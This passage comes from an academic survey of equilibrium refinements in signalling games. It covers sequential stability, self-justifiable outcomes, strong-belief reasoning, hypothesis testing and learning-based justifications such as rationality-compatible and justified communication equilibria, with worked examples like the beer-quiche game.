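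The definition also does not meet all three conditions that seemed necessary to its inventors: backward induction, the repeated elimination of dominated strategies, and invariance, meaning that the answer should not change when someone redraws the game tree without changing the players' plans or payoffs. They found a game in which a stable set does not include the only sequential equilibrium outcome, which violates backward induction. Hillas (1990), in *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, returned to their list of requirements and redefined the concept. Mertens published another definition in 1989 that fixes this problem, but Dilmé describes it as remarkably involved and difficult to use.

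Dilmé's own alternative, sequential stability, applies to a single outcome. An outcome is sequentially stable if, for every pattern of vanishing mistakes, the game with those mistakes has nearly optimal play whose outcome approaches it. Play is nearly optimal if every choice a player makes on purpose gives him a payoff within some $\varepsilon$ of the best he could get, where $\varepsilon$ also vanishes. If this condition had to hold for only one pattern of mistakes instead of every pattern, the definition would describe the outcomes of sequential equilibria.

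Because sequential stability allows slightly suboptimal play, Dilmé can prove that every finite game has a sequentially stable outcome. A game is guaranteed to have a stable set whose members all share one outcome only when its payoffs have no exceptional ties. Economists often use models with such ties, for example because some messages don't directly affect payoffs. In signalling games without these ties, stability and sequential stability select the same outcomes.

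The concept is easier to apply because a sequentially stable outcome exists. If a single pattern of mistakes leaves only one possible outcome, that outcome must be the sequentially stable one, and there is no need to check other patterns. Dilmé uses this argument in a version of Spence's model where the receiver either hires the sender or does not. The receiver wants to hire only if the sender is at least 50% likely to be a high type, and a quarter of senders are. In a numerical example, effort comes in steps of 0.2, a job is worth 1 to the sender, and a unit of effort costs a low type 2 and a high type 1.5. It is enough to consider mistakes that high types make far more often than low types. In the Riley outcome, high types would choose 0.6 and get a payoff of 0.1. In the sequentially stable outcome, all high types and a third of low types choose 0.4, and the receiver hires 80% of this group.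 High types get 0.2 and low types get 0.

The allowance has drawbacks, however. In games where players move only once and simultaneously, every Nash outcome is sequentially stable. This includes the outcome in Manea's example where both players get 0, although they could safely switch to actions that might give them 1. Merging two consecutive moves by the same player can also change which outcomes are sequentially stable, so the concept is not fully invariant.

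Dilmé's 2025 paper on self-justifiable outcomes combines McLennan's rounds with Cho and Kreps's method of testing one outcome at a time. An action is useless under an outcome if it is not a best choice in any sequential equilibrium with that outcome. The analyst excludes such actions in rounds, and the outcome is self-justifiable if some sequential equilibrium still supports it at the end. It is fully self-justifiable if this holds for every order of exclusion. The order makes no difference in signalling games, but it can in other games.

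A three-player game based on Selten's horse, a standard example in the literature on mistakes, shows how the tests carry over. Player 1 can move down or pass to player 2, who can then move down or pass. If both pass, everyone gets 1. If either moves down, player 3 chooses left or right without knowing which of them moved down.

| Who moved down | Player 3 goes left | Player 3 goes right |
|---|---|---|
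| Player 1 | 5, 5, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Player 2 | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

In the equilibrium where both pass, player 1 would gain from moving down if player 3 went left with probability $\ell$ above 1/5, while player 2 would be willing to move only if $\ell$ were at least 1/4. Player 1 therefore gains from moving whenever player 2 would be willing to. By the logic of D1, player 3 should conclude that player 1 moved, and should then go left. This gives player 1 a payoff of 5, so the equilibrium fails. The only remaining outcome is the one where player 1 moves down and player 3 goes left.

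With this extension, Dilmé's concept covers Cho and Kreps's education model if it has finitely many education levels and wages. That model is not a signalling game by Cho and Kreps's own definition, because two firms bid for the worker. The concept also covers models in which someone first makes a hidden investment that affects the sender's type.

### Which condition implies which

Dilmé's comparison includes forward induction equilibrium, which In-Koo Cho introduced in 1987. It extends the idea of the intuitive criterion to general games by excluding deviations from which the deviating player could only lose. Every condition below also implies that the outcome comes from a sequential equilibrium.

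| An outcome that is | is also | in |
|---|---|---|
| stable in Kohlberg and Mertens's sense | sequentially stable | signalling games |
| sequentially stable | fully self-justifiable | all finite games |
| fully self-justifiable | self-justifiable, fully justifiable, and a forward induction equilibrium outcome | all finite games |
| fully justifiable | justifiable in McLennan's sense | all finite games |
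| self-justifiable | able to pass NWBR, D2, D1 and the intuitive criterion, once or in rounds, as well as divinity and universal divinity | signalling games |

In the first row, "stable" means that every small perturbation of the game has an equilibrium with an outcome close to the one in question. The implications shown by the arrows do not generally hold in reverse. For example, both breakfast equilibria are justifiable, but only the beer equilibrium is self-justifiable. In the MBA game with the altered payoffs, the equilibrium without MBAs is self-justifiable but not sequentially stable.

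Several earlier proposals do not fit in this table. The quiche equilibrium is undefeated but unstable, and the equilibrium without MBAs in the original game is stable but not a perfect sequential equilibrium. The map unifies the tests of which types have a reason to deviate from an equilibrium, but it does not connect them to tests of whether the deviators have a better equilibrium in mind.

### Several senders

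With more than one sender, the receiver must also work out who deviated. Vida, Honryo and Āzacis (2026), in *Simple forward induction in monotonic multi-sender signaling games*, illustrate this with twins who are always in the same mood and wear red when it is good and blue when it is bad. Their mother sees one twin in green and the other in blue. Ordinary forward induction may allow her to think that their mood is good and both have broken their habit. A simpler explanation is that their mood is bad and only the twin in green has broken the habit. A receiver's beliefs are called unprejudiced if she assumes a single sender deviated whenever possible.

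Stability supports the simpler explanation when the senders' mistakes are independent. If each twin is equally likely to put on green by mistake in either mood, the good-mood explanation requires a second rare mistake, so its probability vanishes. A stable equilibrium must survive every pattern of mistakes, including this one. Vida and colleagues prove that in finite games of this kind, for all but exceptional payoffs, a stable outcome satisfies both forward induction and unprejudiced beliefs. But this support for the simpler explanation depends on independence, and Merotto and Wolitzky's objection that some hidden shock may have affected several players at once applies equally to twins.

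The result changes the usual prediction about costly signals. Vida and colleagues study games that meet monotonicity conditions like Cho and Sobel's and in which all senders know the same thing, such as two established firms that know their industry's costs and set prices while a potential rival watches. In the only outcome without randomisation that passes their test, the senders reveal their type, and each sends the message he would have sent if the receiver had already known it. If one firm tries an unexpected price to mislead the rival, the rival can still infer the industry's costs from the other firm's price. Neither firm can gain by trying to mislead the rival, so neither has to distort its price to prove what the costs are. In the Riley outcome, a single sender has to distort his message to be believed because no second sender confirms his type.

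### Is instability a reason to reject an equilibrium?

Cho and Sobel used restrictions on beliefs because they found them easier to understand and use than the full implications of stability. Dilmé's results weaken this objection. In signalling games, an analyst can use the condition on $\mu$ and $\nu$ without constructing any sequences of mistakes, and if D1 leaves a single outcome, that outcome is the sequentially stable one.

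The lack of a behavioural story is harder to answer. Players make mistakes in some particular pattern, and an equilibrium needs to survive only that one. If wimps choose beer by mistake ten times as often as surly senders do, a receiver who duels beer-drinkers behaves sensibly, and the quiche equilibrium can persist. It is unstable because of mistakes that these players do not make. Reny's result about statements that the receiver has no good reason to doubt supplies a story of a sort, but only by adding language and a convention about trust to the game.

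Defenders can reply that the modeller seldom knows who makes the mistakes. If an outcome is stable, he doesn't need to know. An unstable outcome may still be right, but anyone who predicts it has to explain why the mistakes would come from the right types. That is hard to do in the breakfast game, with its nine-to-one ratio.

Guaranteed existence is a more solid advantage. Grossman and Perry's test rules out every equilibrium of the education game when there are few low types, but every finite game has a sequentially stable outcome, which also passes every weaker test in the table. For this reason, Cho and Sobel relied on Kohlberg and Mertens's existence theorem.

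But the existence of a stable outcome is no evidence that the outcome is sensible. In a finite version of the education game with few low types and small steps of education, pooling on zero education is unstable. It would collapse if high types made most of the mistakes at the amount of education that the intuitive criterion uses against it. Stability therefore rejects pooling because of the same tiny gain for high types, and anyone who thought it unreasonable to reject pooling on that basis has no new reason to accept it.

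## Would players who reason about each other reach these beliefs?

Most of the tests so far restrict the receiver's beliefs directly and are justified by informal stories about the sender. Epistemic game theory instead starts with assumptions about what the players believe about each other's rationality, then works out which choices fit those assumptions. A restriction on off-path beliefs is easier to defend if it follows from such assumptions.

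*Rationalization in Signaling Games* (Battigalli, 2004) gives an example with two types of sender. The sender can go left, which ends the game and gives him a payoff of 1, or go right, after which the receiver chooses up or down. If he goes right, the first type gets 0 either way, while the second type gets 2 from up and 0 from down. The receiver wants to choose down against the first type and up against the second. The first type always does better by going left, but going right is rational for the second type if he thinks the probability of up is at least 1/2. A receiver who thinks the sender is rational therefore infers that a sender who goes right is the second type, and chooses up. The second type foresees this and goes right.

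This argument uses neither an equilibrium nor a prior. The standard model assumes that the sender knows the receiver's prior, and Battigalli complains that economists often have no compelling reason to assume this beyond convenience.

### Holding on to the sender's rationality

The receiver in this example strongly believes that the sender is rational. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2003), in *Rationalization and Incomplete Information*, define strong belief as being certain of something at the start and remaining certain until a move contradicts it. They then assume, in layers, that both players are rational, that both strongly believe this, that both strongly believe the first two assumptions, and so on. If a message contradicts the deeper layers, the receiver falls back on the deepest one that still fits, so she credits the sender with as much sophistication as his message allows.

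These assumptions lead to an elimination procedure. Let $\Sigma^n$ be the set of type-message pairs that remain after round $n$. In each round, a pair $(t,m)$ survives if $m$ is best for type $t$ under some belief about the receiver's remaining plans. One of her plans survives if it is optimal under beliefs that follow Bayes' rule where it applies and satisfy

$$\mu\big(\{t:(t,m)\in\Sigma^{n-1}\}\,\big|\,m\big)=1\quad\text{whenever } \Sigma^{n-1}\text{ contains a pair with message } m.$$

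If no remaining pair contains $m$, the restrictions from earlier rounds still apply.

On its own, the procedure rules out little in the breakfast game. Neither breakfast is dominated for either type, so each type might still choose either. With a prior of 0.1 on the wimp, the receiver cannot plan to duel after both breakfasts, because her beliefs after the breakfasts she expects must average 0.1. But she may duel after either one if she did not expect it. Later rounds eliminate nothing more. The procedure even allows wimps to drink beer while surly senders eat quiche, which is not an equilibrium.

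The education game gives a similar result. As with plain dominance, neither type acquires more than one unit of education, but any amount up to that remains possible for both. Battigalli studies a related model in which education also raises productivity. With weak assumptions about beliefs, only the Riley outcome remains if the two types differ enough, but otherwise the procedure only sets bounds on education.

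### Adding an expected outcome

To test an equilibrium, Battigalli and Siniscalchi add the assumption that players expect its outcome. In the quiche equilibrium, both types expect the receiver to spare quiche-eaters, and she expects everyone to eat quiche. They make no assumption about her response to beer. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The wimp expects 3 from quiche and could get at most 2 from beer, so he eats quiche. The surly type may choose either. The receiver spares quiche-eaters but may duel beer-drinkers.
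2. Only surly senders can still drink beer, so the receiver spares beer-drinkers too.
3. Each type expects her to spare him whatever he has, so each chooses his favourite breakfast.
4. The receiver must now expect surly senders to drink beer, but by assumption she expects them to eat quiche. No belief satisfies both requirements, so nothing survives.

The beer equilibrium passes the same test. If players expect everyone to drink beer and be spared, surly senders never eat quiche. The receiver therefore duels quiche-eaters, so wimps drink beer too, which is consistent with what the players expected.

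Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that an outcome survives this procedure exactly when it is self-confirming and passes the iterated intuitive criterion, which excludes types in rounds. If anything survives the fourth round of the procedure, the outcome passes the ordinary intuitive criterion.

A self-confirming outcome is one in which each player does the best he can given beliefs that fit everything he could learn from a record of past play. This requirement is weaker than equilibrium because beliefs about responses that never occur can be wrong and can differ between types. In an example from Battigalli and Catonini, two types each get 1 from their usual message. Another message would bring one of two responses, between which the receiver is indifferent. Each type would get 3 from one response and nothing from the other, but the types want different responses. Each may stay with the usual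 message because he thinks the response he wants has probability below 1/3. In an equilibrium, both types face the same response probabilities, which add up to 1, so at least one type would gain by deviating. The outcome in which both stay is therefore not an equilibrium outcome, although it passes the iterated intuitive criterion.

### One sender or several?

Whether types may hold different expectations also distinguishes the intuitive criterion from divinity. Sobel and colleagues show this with the second game described earlier, in which the sender can take his equilibrium payoff for certain or send one of the unused messages. They eliminate choices in rounds and ask whether every type can still take the certain payoff.

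The test can treat the sender's types as separate players, each with his own belief about how the receiver will respond, or as one player who holds a single belief before learning his type. With separate players, the test is equivalent to the iterated intuitive criterion. With one player, and unused messages tested one at a time, it is equivalent to co-divinity, a slightly weaker version of divinity.

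In the lawsuit, both types of defendant offer 5 in equilibrium. A careful defendant gains from offering 3 if the plaintiff accepts with probability above 1/3, and a negligent one gains if that probability is above 3/4. If the types are separate players, a careful defendant may expect the plaintiff to refuse while a negligent one expects her to accept. The low offer would then come only from negligent defendants, and she would be right to refuse it.

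If both types share an expectation $q$, there are three cases apart from ties:

| Expected chance that she accepts 3 | Who offers 3 | Probability of negligence after the offer |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | nobody | – |
| between 1/3 and 3/4 | careful defendants | 0 |
| above 3/4 | both | 1/2 |

The probability of negligence never exceeds 1/2, and the plaintiff refuses only if it is at least 3/5. She therefore accepts, both types prefer to offer 3, and the equilibrium fails. This argument gives the same result as divinity without assuming anything about odds.

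Co-divinity is weaker than divinity because it allows a sender to be unsure what the receiver will believe. He may think she is equally likely to treat him very well or very badly, even if no single belief would make her willing to do both. Divinity requires him to expect a response, possibly randomised, that is best for her under one belief. Battigalli and Catonini see little reason for this requirement. A sender who deviates on purpose evidently doesn't expect the response that the equilibrium prescribes, so the equilibrium cannot be his reason for being certain of her belief.

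### Several possible deviations

Battigalli and Catonini derive divinity from assumptions about how the players reason. They assume that both players initially expect the equilibrium outcome, and that the receiver believes the sender's expectations do not depend on his type, even after a surprise. They give two reasons for this independence hypothesis. The sender may have formed his expectations before learning his type, or the receiver may have no idea in which direction his type would shift them. They also assume strong belief in rationality, again in layers.

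Every divine outcome satisfies their assumptions, but so do some others. One reason is that divinity restricts beliefs after each deviation separately, as if the sender had no other deviation available. They illustrate this with a job candidate who is equally likely to be good or bad. He can stop after a bachelor's degree (BSc), continue to a master's (MSc) or take a PhD. The employer then gives him one of three positions, each better paid than the last. Each cell gives the candidate's payoff, then the employer's.

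| Degree and type | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSc, either type | 0, 3 | 4, 2 | 9, 0 |
| MSc, good | −2, 3 | 2, 5 | 7, 3 |
| MSc, bad | −3, 3 | 1, 2 | 6, 0 |
| PhD, good | −5, 3 | −1, 5 | 4, 6 |
| PhD, bad | −8, 3 | −4, 2 | 1, 0 |

In one equilibrium, everyone stops at the BSc and gets position 1. The employer would also give position 1 to someone with an MSc and position 2 to someone with a PhD.

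Divinity rejects this equilibrium because both types would want the MSc. The employer would never give position 3 to someone with an MSc. A good candidate gains from the degree if the chance of position 2 is above 1/2, and a bad one if it is above 3/4. Since the good candidate gains at a lower chance, divinity requires the employer to think that a candidate with an MSc is at least 50% likely to be good, and she therefore gives him position 2.

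But suppose the employer thinks that candidates expect the position that matches their degree, which is position 2 for an MSc and position 3 for a PhD. Good candidates would then choose the PhD, which pays them 4 rather than 2. Bad candidates would get 1 from either degree, so some might choose the MSc. Only bad candidates would then have an MSc, and position 1 would be the right response to it. If bad candidates chose each degree half the time, a third of those with PhDs would be bad, and position 2 would be a best response to a PhD. The equilibrium is therefore consistent with a reasonable theory of why people deviate.

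The comparison of tempting responses correctly shows that a good candidate prefers the MSc to the BSc in more cases than a bad one. But he may not choose the MSc, because the same expectations can make the PhD even more attractive. Sobel and colleagues give a similar example and warn that testing one message at a time can reject equilibria unreasonably. This problem cannot arise in the breakfast game or the lawsuit, which each have only one unused message.

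If the receiver may use a theory that covers several messages, she should use it consistently. Battigalli and Catonini describe a firm that has high potential with probability 2/3 and low potential otherwise. It can pay out its profits, which is worth 0, or reinvest them in one of two equivalent projects. An investor then offers equity, debt or nothing. A firm that reinvests and gets no money loses 1. Equity is worth 2 to a high-potential firm and 1 to a low-potential one, while debt is worth 3 to a high-potential firm and 0 to a low-potential one. The investor profits from financing high-potential firms and loses money on low-potential ones.

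Under Sobel and colleagues' test, all firms could pay out their profits because the investor would refuse to finance either project. If she saw the first project, she might suppose that firms expected equity for it and debt for the second. Low-potential firms would then choose the first project and high-potential firms the second, so she would refuse. If she saw the second project, she might suppose the reverse and refuse again. The test allows this change of theory even though her first theory already explained the second project as the choice of a high-potential firm.

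Battigalli and Catonini require her to keep a theory that can explain both messages. Reinvesting is more attractive to high-potential firms under any shared expectation. So under any one theory, there is at least one project that at least twice as many high-potential firms as low-potential firms choose, and she must finance it. A high-potential firm may not know which project this is, but it can choose the one it thinks more likely to get money and expect at least 0.5. It therefore reinvests, and the outcome fails.

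### Dropping the theory that failed

All of these procedures let the receiver keep part of her original theory after a surprise. In Pietro Ortoleva's 2012 hypothesis-testing model, a person drops her theory if she observes something that it made too unlikely. She then multiplies the weight she had given each alternative theory by the probability that theory gave to what she saw, adopts the one with the highest product, and updates it by Bayes' rule. *Testing Rational Hypotheses in Signaling Games* (Dominiak and Lee, 2022) and *Hypothesis testing equilibrium in signaling games* (Sun, 2016) apply hypothesis testing to signalling games.

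Suppose the receiver in the breakfast game expected everyone to eat quiche and then sees a beer. One alternative theory is that only surly senders drink beer, and another is that only wimps do. Beer has a probability of 0.9 under the first theory and 0.1 under the second. She adopts the second only if, before seeing the beer, she gave it more than nine times as much weight as the first, which is the same ratio the quiche equilibrium required for mistakes. Hypothesis testing allows this, since she may start with any weights.

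Suppose the receiver considers only theories in which both types have the same expectations and respond to them optimally. Let $d_B$ and $d_Q$ be the probabilities of a duel that they expect after beer and quiche. Switching from quiche to beer changes the wimp's payoff by $2(d_Q-d_B)-1$ and the surly type's by $2(d_Q-d_B)+1$. Whenever a wimp would be willing to drink beer, a surly sender would strictly prefer it. The receiver therefore never puts the probability of a wimp above 0.1 after beer, so she doesn't duel. The quiche equilibrium fails even though she has stopped believing in it and the wimp can no longer be sure of getting his equilibrium payoff of 3.

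Giving up the old theory matters more in the education game. Take pooling on zero education again, with one low type in ten and a wage of 1.9. An employer who sees 0.15 units of education may adopt the theory that all workers now expect a low wage without education and so choose 0.15. She then still pays 1.9, so the high type would lose by deviating. The equilibrium therefore survives, although the intuitive criterion rejects it.

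Sun's version cannot support pooling in this way. Sun finds that if only messages with zero probability count as surprises, every hypothesis testing equilibrium is a sequential equilibrium that passes the intuitive criterion, though some equilibria that pass the criterion are not hypothesis testing equilibria. If very unlikely messages also count as surprises, a hypothesis testing equilibrium may not be sequential. For example, an employer who expects 1% of workers to have no education may drop a correct theory when she meets one of them.

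### When an extra assumption weakens the prediction

Under strong belief, assuming more about the players' beliefs can make possible an outcome that was previously ruled out, as the game with left and right illustrates. Without further assumptions, the second type goes right. If we also assume that the sender expects the receiver to choose down, and that both players take this for granted, going right is irrational for both types. If the sender goes right anyway, the receiver can no longer explain it by a rational sender with that expectation, so she may believe anything under the procedure. She may take him for the first type and choose down, so the second type now goes left instead of right.

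*Monotonicity and Robust Implementation Under Forward‐Induction Reasoning* (2026) proves that this cannot happen when the added restrictions concern only initial beliefs about types. Such restrictions can never add moves to the prediction, so running the procedure without them covers every move that players could make under any of them. The paper uses this result to show that the designer of a multi-stage mechanism can rely on forward induction without knowing participants' initial beliefs about each other's types.

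Setting the prior probability of a wimp at 0.1 is a restriction of this harmless kind, but assuming that everyone expects the quiche outcome is not, because that assumption concerns behaviour. The effect of an assumption about behaviour depends on which beliefs the receiver gives up when a message contradicts it.

### Trusting an outcome that has just failed

A receiver who expected quiche and sees beer was wrong about what this sender would do. The test of the quiche equilibrium assumes she still believes that he expected her to spare him if he ate quiche. Battigalli and Catonini suggest that players can come to share an expectation of the outcome from long-run data on many encounters. One sender drinking beer gives her no reason to doubt that senders know such data. Without a record of past play, the beer is evidence that the sender never expected the quiche outcome, so she has much less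 reason to keep believing that he expected to be spared for eating quiche.

The breakfast game doesn't need this assumption. The players reach the beer outcome without expecting any equilibrium in advance, given only the prior of 0.1, strong belief in rationality, and the hypothesis that the sender's expectations are independent of his type. By the calculation above, a beer-drinker is a wimp with probability at most 0.1, so the receiver spares him. Surly senders foresee this and drink beer, which gives them 3. Anyone who eats quiche must then be a wimp, so the receiver duels him, and wimps therefore drink beer too. The same assumptions don't settle the education game with few low types, because a shared expectation can lead both types to acquire 0.15 units. The case against pooling in that game does depend on trust in the old wage.

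The procedure also assumes that players reason about each other through several layers. When it eliminates everything, the analyst learns that the assumptions contradict each other but not which one is false. For the quiche outcome, the contradiction appears only in the fourth round. A surly sender has to realise that the receiver would recognise him by his beer, and the receiver has to expect him to realise this. If surly senders do not expect receivers to make that inference, they will go on eating quiche for fear of a duel, even though no receiver would have fought them for drinking beer.

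## Would experienced players learn these beliefs?

A surly sender who plays the game often enough can test his fear that ordering beer will lead to a duel by trying it once, rather than working out what receivers would infer. On this view, off-path messages come from newcomers who are experimenting, and receivers learn from experience which types try each message. Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*, derive restrictions on beliefs from this idea.

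### Why some types experiment more

Their model has large populations of senders and receivers. Each period, every sender plays one round of the game with a new, randomly chosen receiver. Senders keep the same type for life. After each round, both players know the sender's type, his message and the response, but the sender doesn't find out how the receiver would have responded to any other message. Each player survives to the next period with probability $\gamma$, and newcomers replace those who leave. Newcomers don't know how the other population behaves, but they assume its behaviour is stable and learn about it only from their own encounters.

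A receiver learns the same amount whatever she does, so she chooses the best response given her experience. A sender has a reason to experiment, because he can keep using a message that turns out well. The value of experimenting depends on $\beta=\gamma\delta$, where $\delta$ is the weight he gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's.

In Fudenberg and He's introductory example, the sender is equally likely to be a high or a low type. He can stay out, which gives both players a payoff of 0, or enter.

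| Type that enters | Receiver accepts | Receiver refuses |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 2 | −2, 0 |
| Low | 1, −1 | −3, 0 |

In one equilibrium nobody enters, because the receiver would believe an entrant is a low type with probability at least 2/3 and would refuse him. The intuitive criterion allows this equilibrium because either type could gain by entering, but D1 rules it out.

Suppose a newcomer thinks that receivers either always accept or always refuse, with equal probability. He can enter once, continue if the receiver accepts, and stay out for good if she refuses. For a high type, this plan is worth

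$$\tfrac12\cdot\frac{2}{1-\beta}-\tfrac12\cdot2=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta},$$

which is positive for any $\beta$ above 0. For a low type it is worth $\tfrac12\cdot\frac{1}{1-\beta}-\tfrac12\cdot3$, which is positive only if $\beta$ is above 2/3. High types therefore experiment whenever low types do, and sometimes when low types don't.

To extend this to other beliefs and games, Fudenberg and He use the Gittins index, a measure of how much an uncertain option is worth trying. For type $t$ and message $m$ it is

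$$G(t,m)=\sup_{\tau}\frac{E\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\tau-1}\beta^k u_S(t,m,a_k)\right]}{E\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\tau-1}\beta^k\right]},$$

where $a_k$ is the response to each successive trial and $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop. If the sender's beliefs about different messages are independent, he does best by always sending the message with the highest index.

For any stopping rule, the fraction equals the type's payoff in a single round against the discounted average of the responses he expects before he stops. This mixture of responses doesn't depend on his type. For the newcomer above, with $\beta=0.9$, the mixture is 91% acceptance and 9% refusal, so the index for entering is 1.64 for a high type and 0.64 for a low type. If one type finds a message more attractive than another type does against every mixture of responses, he also has more reason to experiment with it.

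### The compatibility order

Fudenberg and He call a message $m$ more type-compatible with $t'$ than with $t''$ if, for every strategy $\sigma_R$ of the receiver,

$$u_S(t'',m,\sigma_R)\ge\max_{m'\ne m}u_S(t'',m',\sigma_R)\ \Longrightarrow\ u_S(t',m,\sigma_R)>\max_{m'\ne m}u_S(t',m',\sigma_R).$$

Whenever $t''$ would be willing to send $m$, $t'$ would strictly prefer to send it. The same ranking provably holds when the two types experiment, if they have the same beliefs and patience.

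Two types that start with the same beliefs may soon disagree, because they try different messages. Fudenberg and He deal with this by imagining that both types would meet the same sequence of responses to each message. They show that $t'$ then makes his first use of $m$, and every later use, at least as early in life as $t''$ does. The population of $t'$ therefore sends $m$ at least as often, and Bayes' rule gives

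$$\frac{\mu(t'\mid m)}{\mu(t''\mid m)}\ge\frac{p(t')}{p(t'')}.$$

Divinity uses the same inequality, but here it follows from how often each type experiments. Receivers learn it only if the more compatible type also sends the message often enough, which patient, long-lived senders do if the message might give them more than their equilibrium payoff.

In the breakfast game, beer is more compatible with the surly type, so surly senders try it at least as often as wimps. The quiche equilibrium requires wimps to try it at least nine times as often as surly senders. Experienced receivers therefore don't duel beer-drinkers, and the quiche equilibrium fails. *Sequential Equilibria* let the analyst choose the rates of mistakes, whereas in this model the payoffs restrict them. *Player-Compatible Learning and Player-Compatible Equilibrium* (2017) extends the approach beyond signalling games.

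### Rationality-compatible equilibrium

A newcomer who knows nothing about receivers' payoffs may experiment in the hope of a response that no sensible receiver would give. In their companion paper on payoff information, Fudenberg and He consider an entry game in which the receiver can accept the sender, refuse, or give the sender a gift. A strong sender gets 2 if accepted, −1 if refused and 1 if given the gift, while a weak sender gets 1, −1 and 3. The receiver never wants to give the gift, but weak newcomers who don't know this may keep entering longer than strong ones. If newcomers do know it, strong ones experiment at least as often as weak ones.

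The companion paper therefore assumes that players know each other's payoffs. Its compatibility order has the same definition as before, except that $\sigma_R$ may now use only responses that are best under some belief. Let $D(m)$ again be the set of types that the intuitive criterion does not exclude after $m$. A rationality-compatible equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every response to $m$ is best under a belief that

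- puts all its probability on types in $D(m)$, and
- satisfies the odds inequality for every pair of types that the order ranks.

If $D(m)$ is empty, the receiver may believe that the sender is any type for which $m$ is not dominated. When the receiver's strategy mixes several responses, each response may be best under a different belief. This is because the mixture can describe a population of receivers with different experiences.

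Fudenberg and He call an outcome patiently stable if it is the limit of steady states as lifetimes become long and then players become patient. They prove that every patiently stable outcome is rationality-compatible if receivers have a strictly best response to each on-path message. Types outside $D(m)$ get probability zero because experienced senders know the payoff from their usual message and rarely experiment with one that could only give them less. The result supports the informal argument by Sobel and colleagues that players learn their equilibrium payoffs before they know much about other responses.

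Knowing the payoffs can also leave beliefs less restricted. If no sensible response to a message could give any type more than its equilibrium payoff, newcomers may never send that message. Receivers then keep whatever belief about it they started with.

Every rationality-compatible equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion, and every divine equilibrium is rationality-compatible. Fudenberg and He use an example to show that rationality compatibility is weaker than divinity. The game has three messages, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and two responses, $A$ and $B$, and the sender is of the first type with probability 2/3.

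| Message and type | Response $A$ | Response $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$, first type | 0, 1 | −1, 0 |
| $x$, second type | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| $y$, first type | 2, 1 | −1, 0 |
| $y$, second type | 1, 0 | −1, 1 |
| $z$, first type | 5, 0 | −3, 1 |
| $z$, second type | 0, 1 | −2, 0 |

In one equilibrium both types send $x$ and get 0, and the receiver would respond to $y$ or $z$ with $B$. The first type gains from $y$ if the probability of $A$ is above 1/3, and the second type if it is above 1/2. Under divinity the receiver must therefore assign the first type a probability of at least 2/3 after $y$. She then responds with $A$, so both types deviate and the equilibrium fails.

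The compatibility order doesn't rank the types at $y$, because it also takes $z$ into account. Suppose a sender expects $A$ half the time after every message. The second type does best with $y$, which gives him 0, but the first type gets 1 from $z$ and only 0.5 from $y$. First types may therefore try $z$ when second types with the same beliefs try $y$, so seeing $y$ need not make the first type more likely. The equilibrium is therefore rationality-compatible. Battigalli and Catonini's job candidates, who could choose a PhD instead of a master's degree, illustrated the same weakness of divinity.

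Rationality-compatibility is a necessary condition, so an equilibrium that meets it might still not arise from learning. Fudenberg and He also give a sufficient condition. In a uniform rationality-compatible equilibrium, no type would deviate to a message under any belief that satisfies the odds inequalities and excludes types for which that message is dominated. With some additional strictness, the outcome of such an equilibrium is patiently stable for some initial beliefs. It is also the outcome of a universally divine equilibrium. But some games, including the breakfast game, have no uniform equilibrium. In that game, the inequality allows a receiver who sees quiche to keep her belief of 0.1 that the sender is a wimp, and the wimp would then deviate from the beer equilibrium. The beer outcome is still patiently stable, because at least one outcome must be patiently stable and the quiche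 outcome is not.

### Newcomers who can speak

Clark and Fudenberg, in *Justified Communication Equilibrium*, let the sender add a free statement about his type to his costly message. Senders actually try the speech that Cho and Kreps imagined. Receivers also learn how to treat a sender who says nothing, a question that Stiglitz's objection had left open.

Let $\tilde D(t,m)$ and $\tilde D^0(t,m)$ be the sets of responses that make type $t$ gain or break even, as in D1, but now including mixtures of responses that are best under different beliefs. Type $t$ is justified for $m$ unless

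$$\tilde D(t,m)\cup\tilde D^0(t,m)\subseteq\bigcup_{t'\ne t}\tilde D(t',m).$$

The rule for excluding types is the one in D2, applied to a larger set of responses. If it excludes every type, all of them count as justified. In a justified communication equilibrium, each message has at least one statement after which receivers use only responses that are best for a receiver who is certain that the sender is a justified type.

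Clark and Fudenberg prove that every stable outcome of their learning model is a justified communication equilibrium, under three assumptions. First, for every set of types, senders have a statement claiming that their type belongs to it. Second, receivers believe such a claim until they meet someone who has made it falsely with the same message. Third, senders play many more rounds than receivers, as firms do when they hire workers, so most receivers meet only experienced senders. Whenever an unjustified type could do at least as well by lying, some other type would strictly gain from the same move, and experienced senders of that type would already be making it. Few receivers therefore meet a liar in a stable outcome, and most continue to believe the claims.

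In Wolitzky's hiring game, which also appears in their paper, this rules out the equilibrium in which no firm hires. D1 had allowed it. With different payoffs, the two tests disagree the other way round:

| Firm's quality | Worker tries hard | Makes a moderate effort | Slacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16, 2 | 1, 0 | −5, −3 |
| Medium | 8, 1 | 6, 0 | −4, −2 |
| Low | 4, −8 | 1, 0 | −1, 4 |

No single belief makes both hard work and slacking best for the worker. If she responds optimally to one belief, a medium-quality firm gains from hiring whenever a low-quality firm would break even. D1 therefore excludes the low-quality firm, and the equilibrium without hiring fails.

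But newly hired workers may trust a firm's claim and try hard, while those who have worked for low-quality firms slack. If a share $x$ of workers try hard and the rest slack, a low-quality firm gains from hiring when $x$ is above 0.20, a high-quality firm when it is above 0.24, and a medium-quality firm when it is above 0.33. Low-quality firms therefore have the most reason to keep hiring, so experienced workers are right to slack. Clark and Fudenberg show that the equilibrium without hiring can persist in this way.

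Clark and Fudenberg's concept is at least as strict as rationality-compatible equilibrium. If all types rank all mixtures of justifiable responses in the same order, it selects the same outcomes as D1, including the Riley outcome under Cho and Sobel's assumptions. It therefore supports D1's strongest conclusion, but only if receivers initially trust what senders say. Clark and Fudenberg describe a game in which one type always prefers to stay out and the other would enter if the receiver recognised him. If receivers start out suspicious of every entrant, whatever he says, both types can stay out for good, an outcome that even the intuitive criterion rejects.

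### Markets that keep moving

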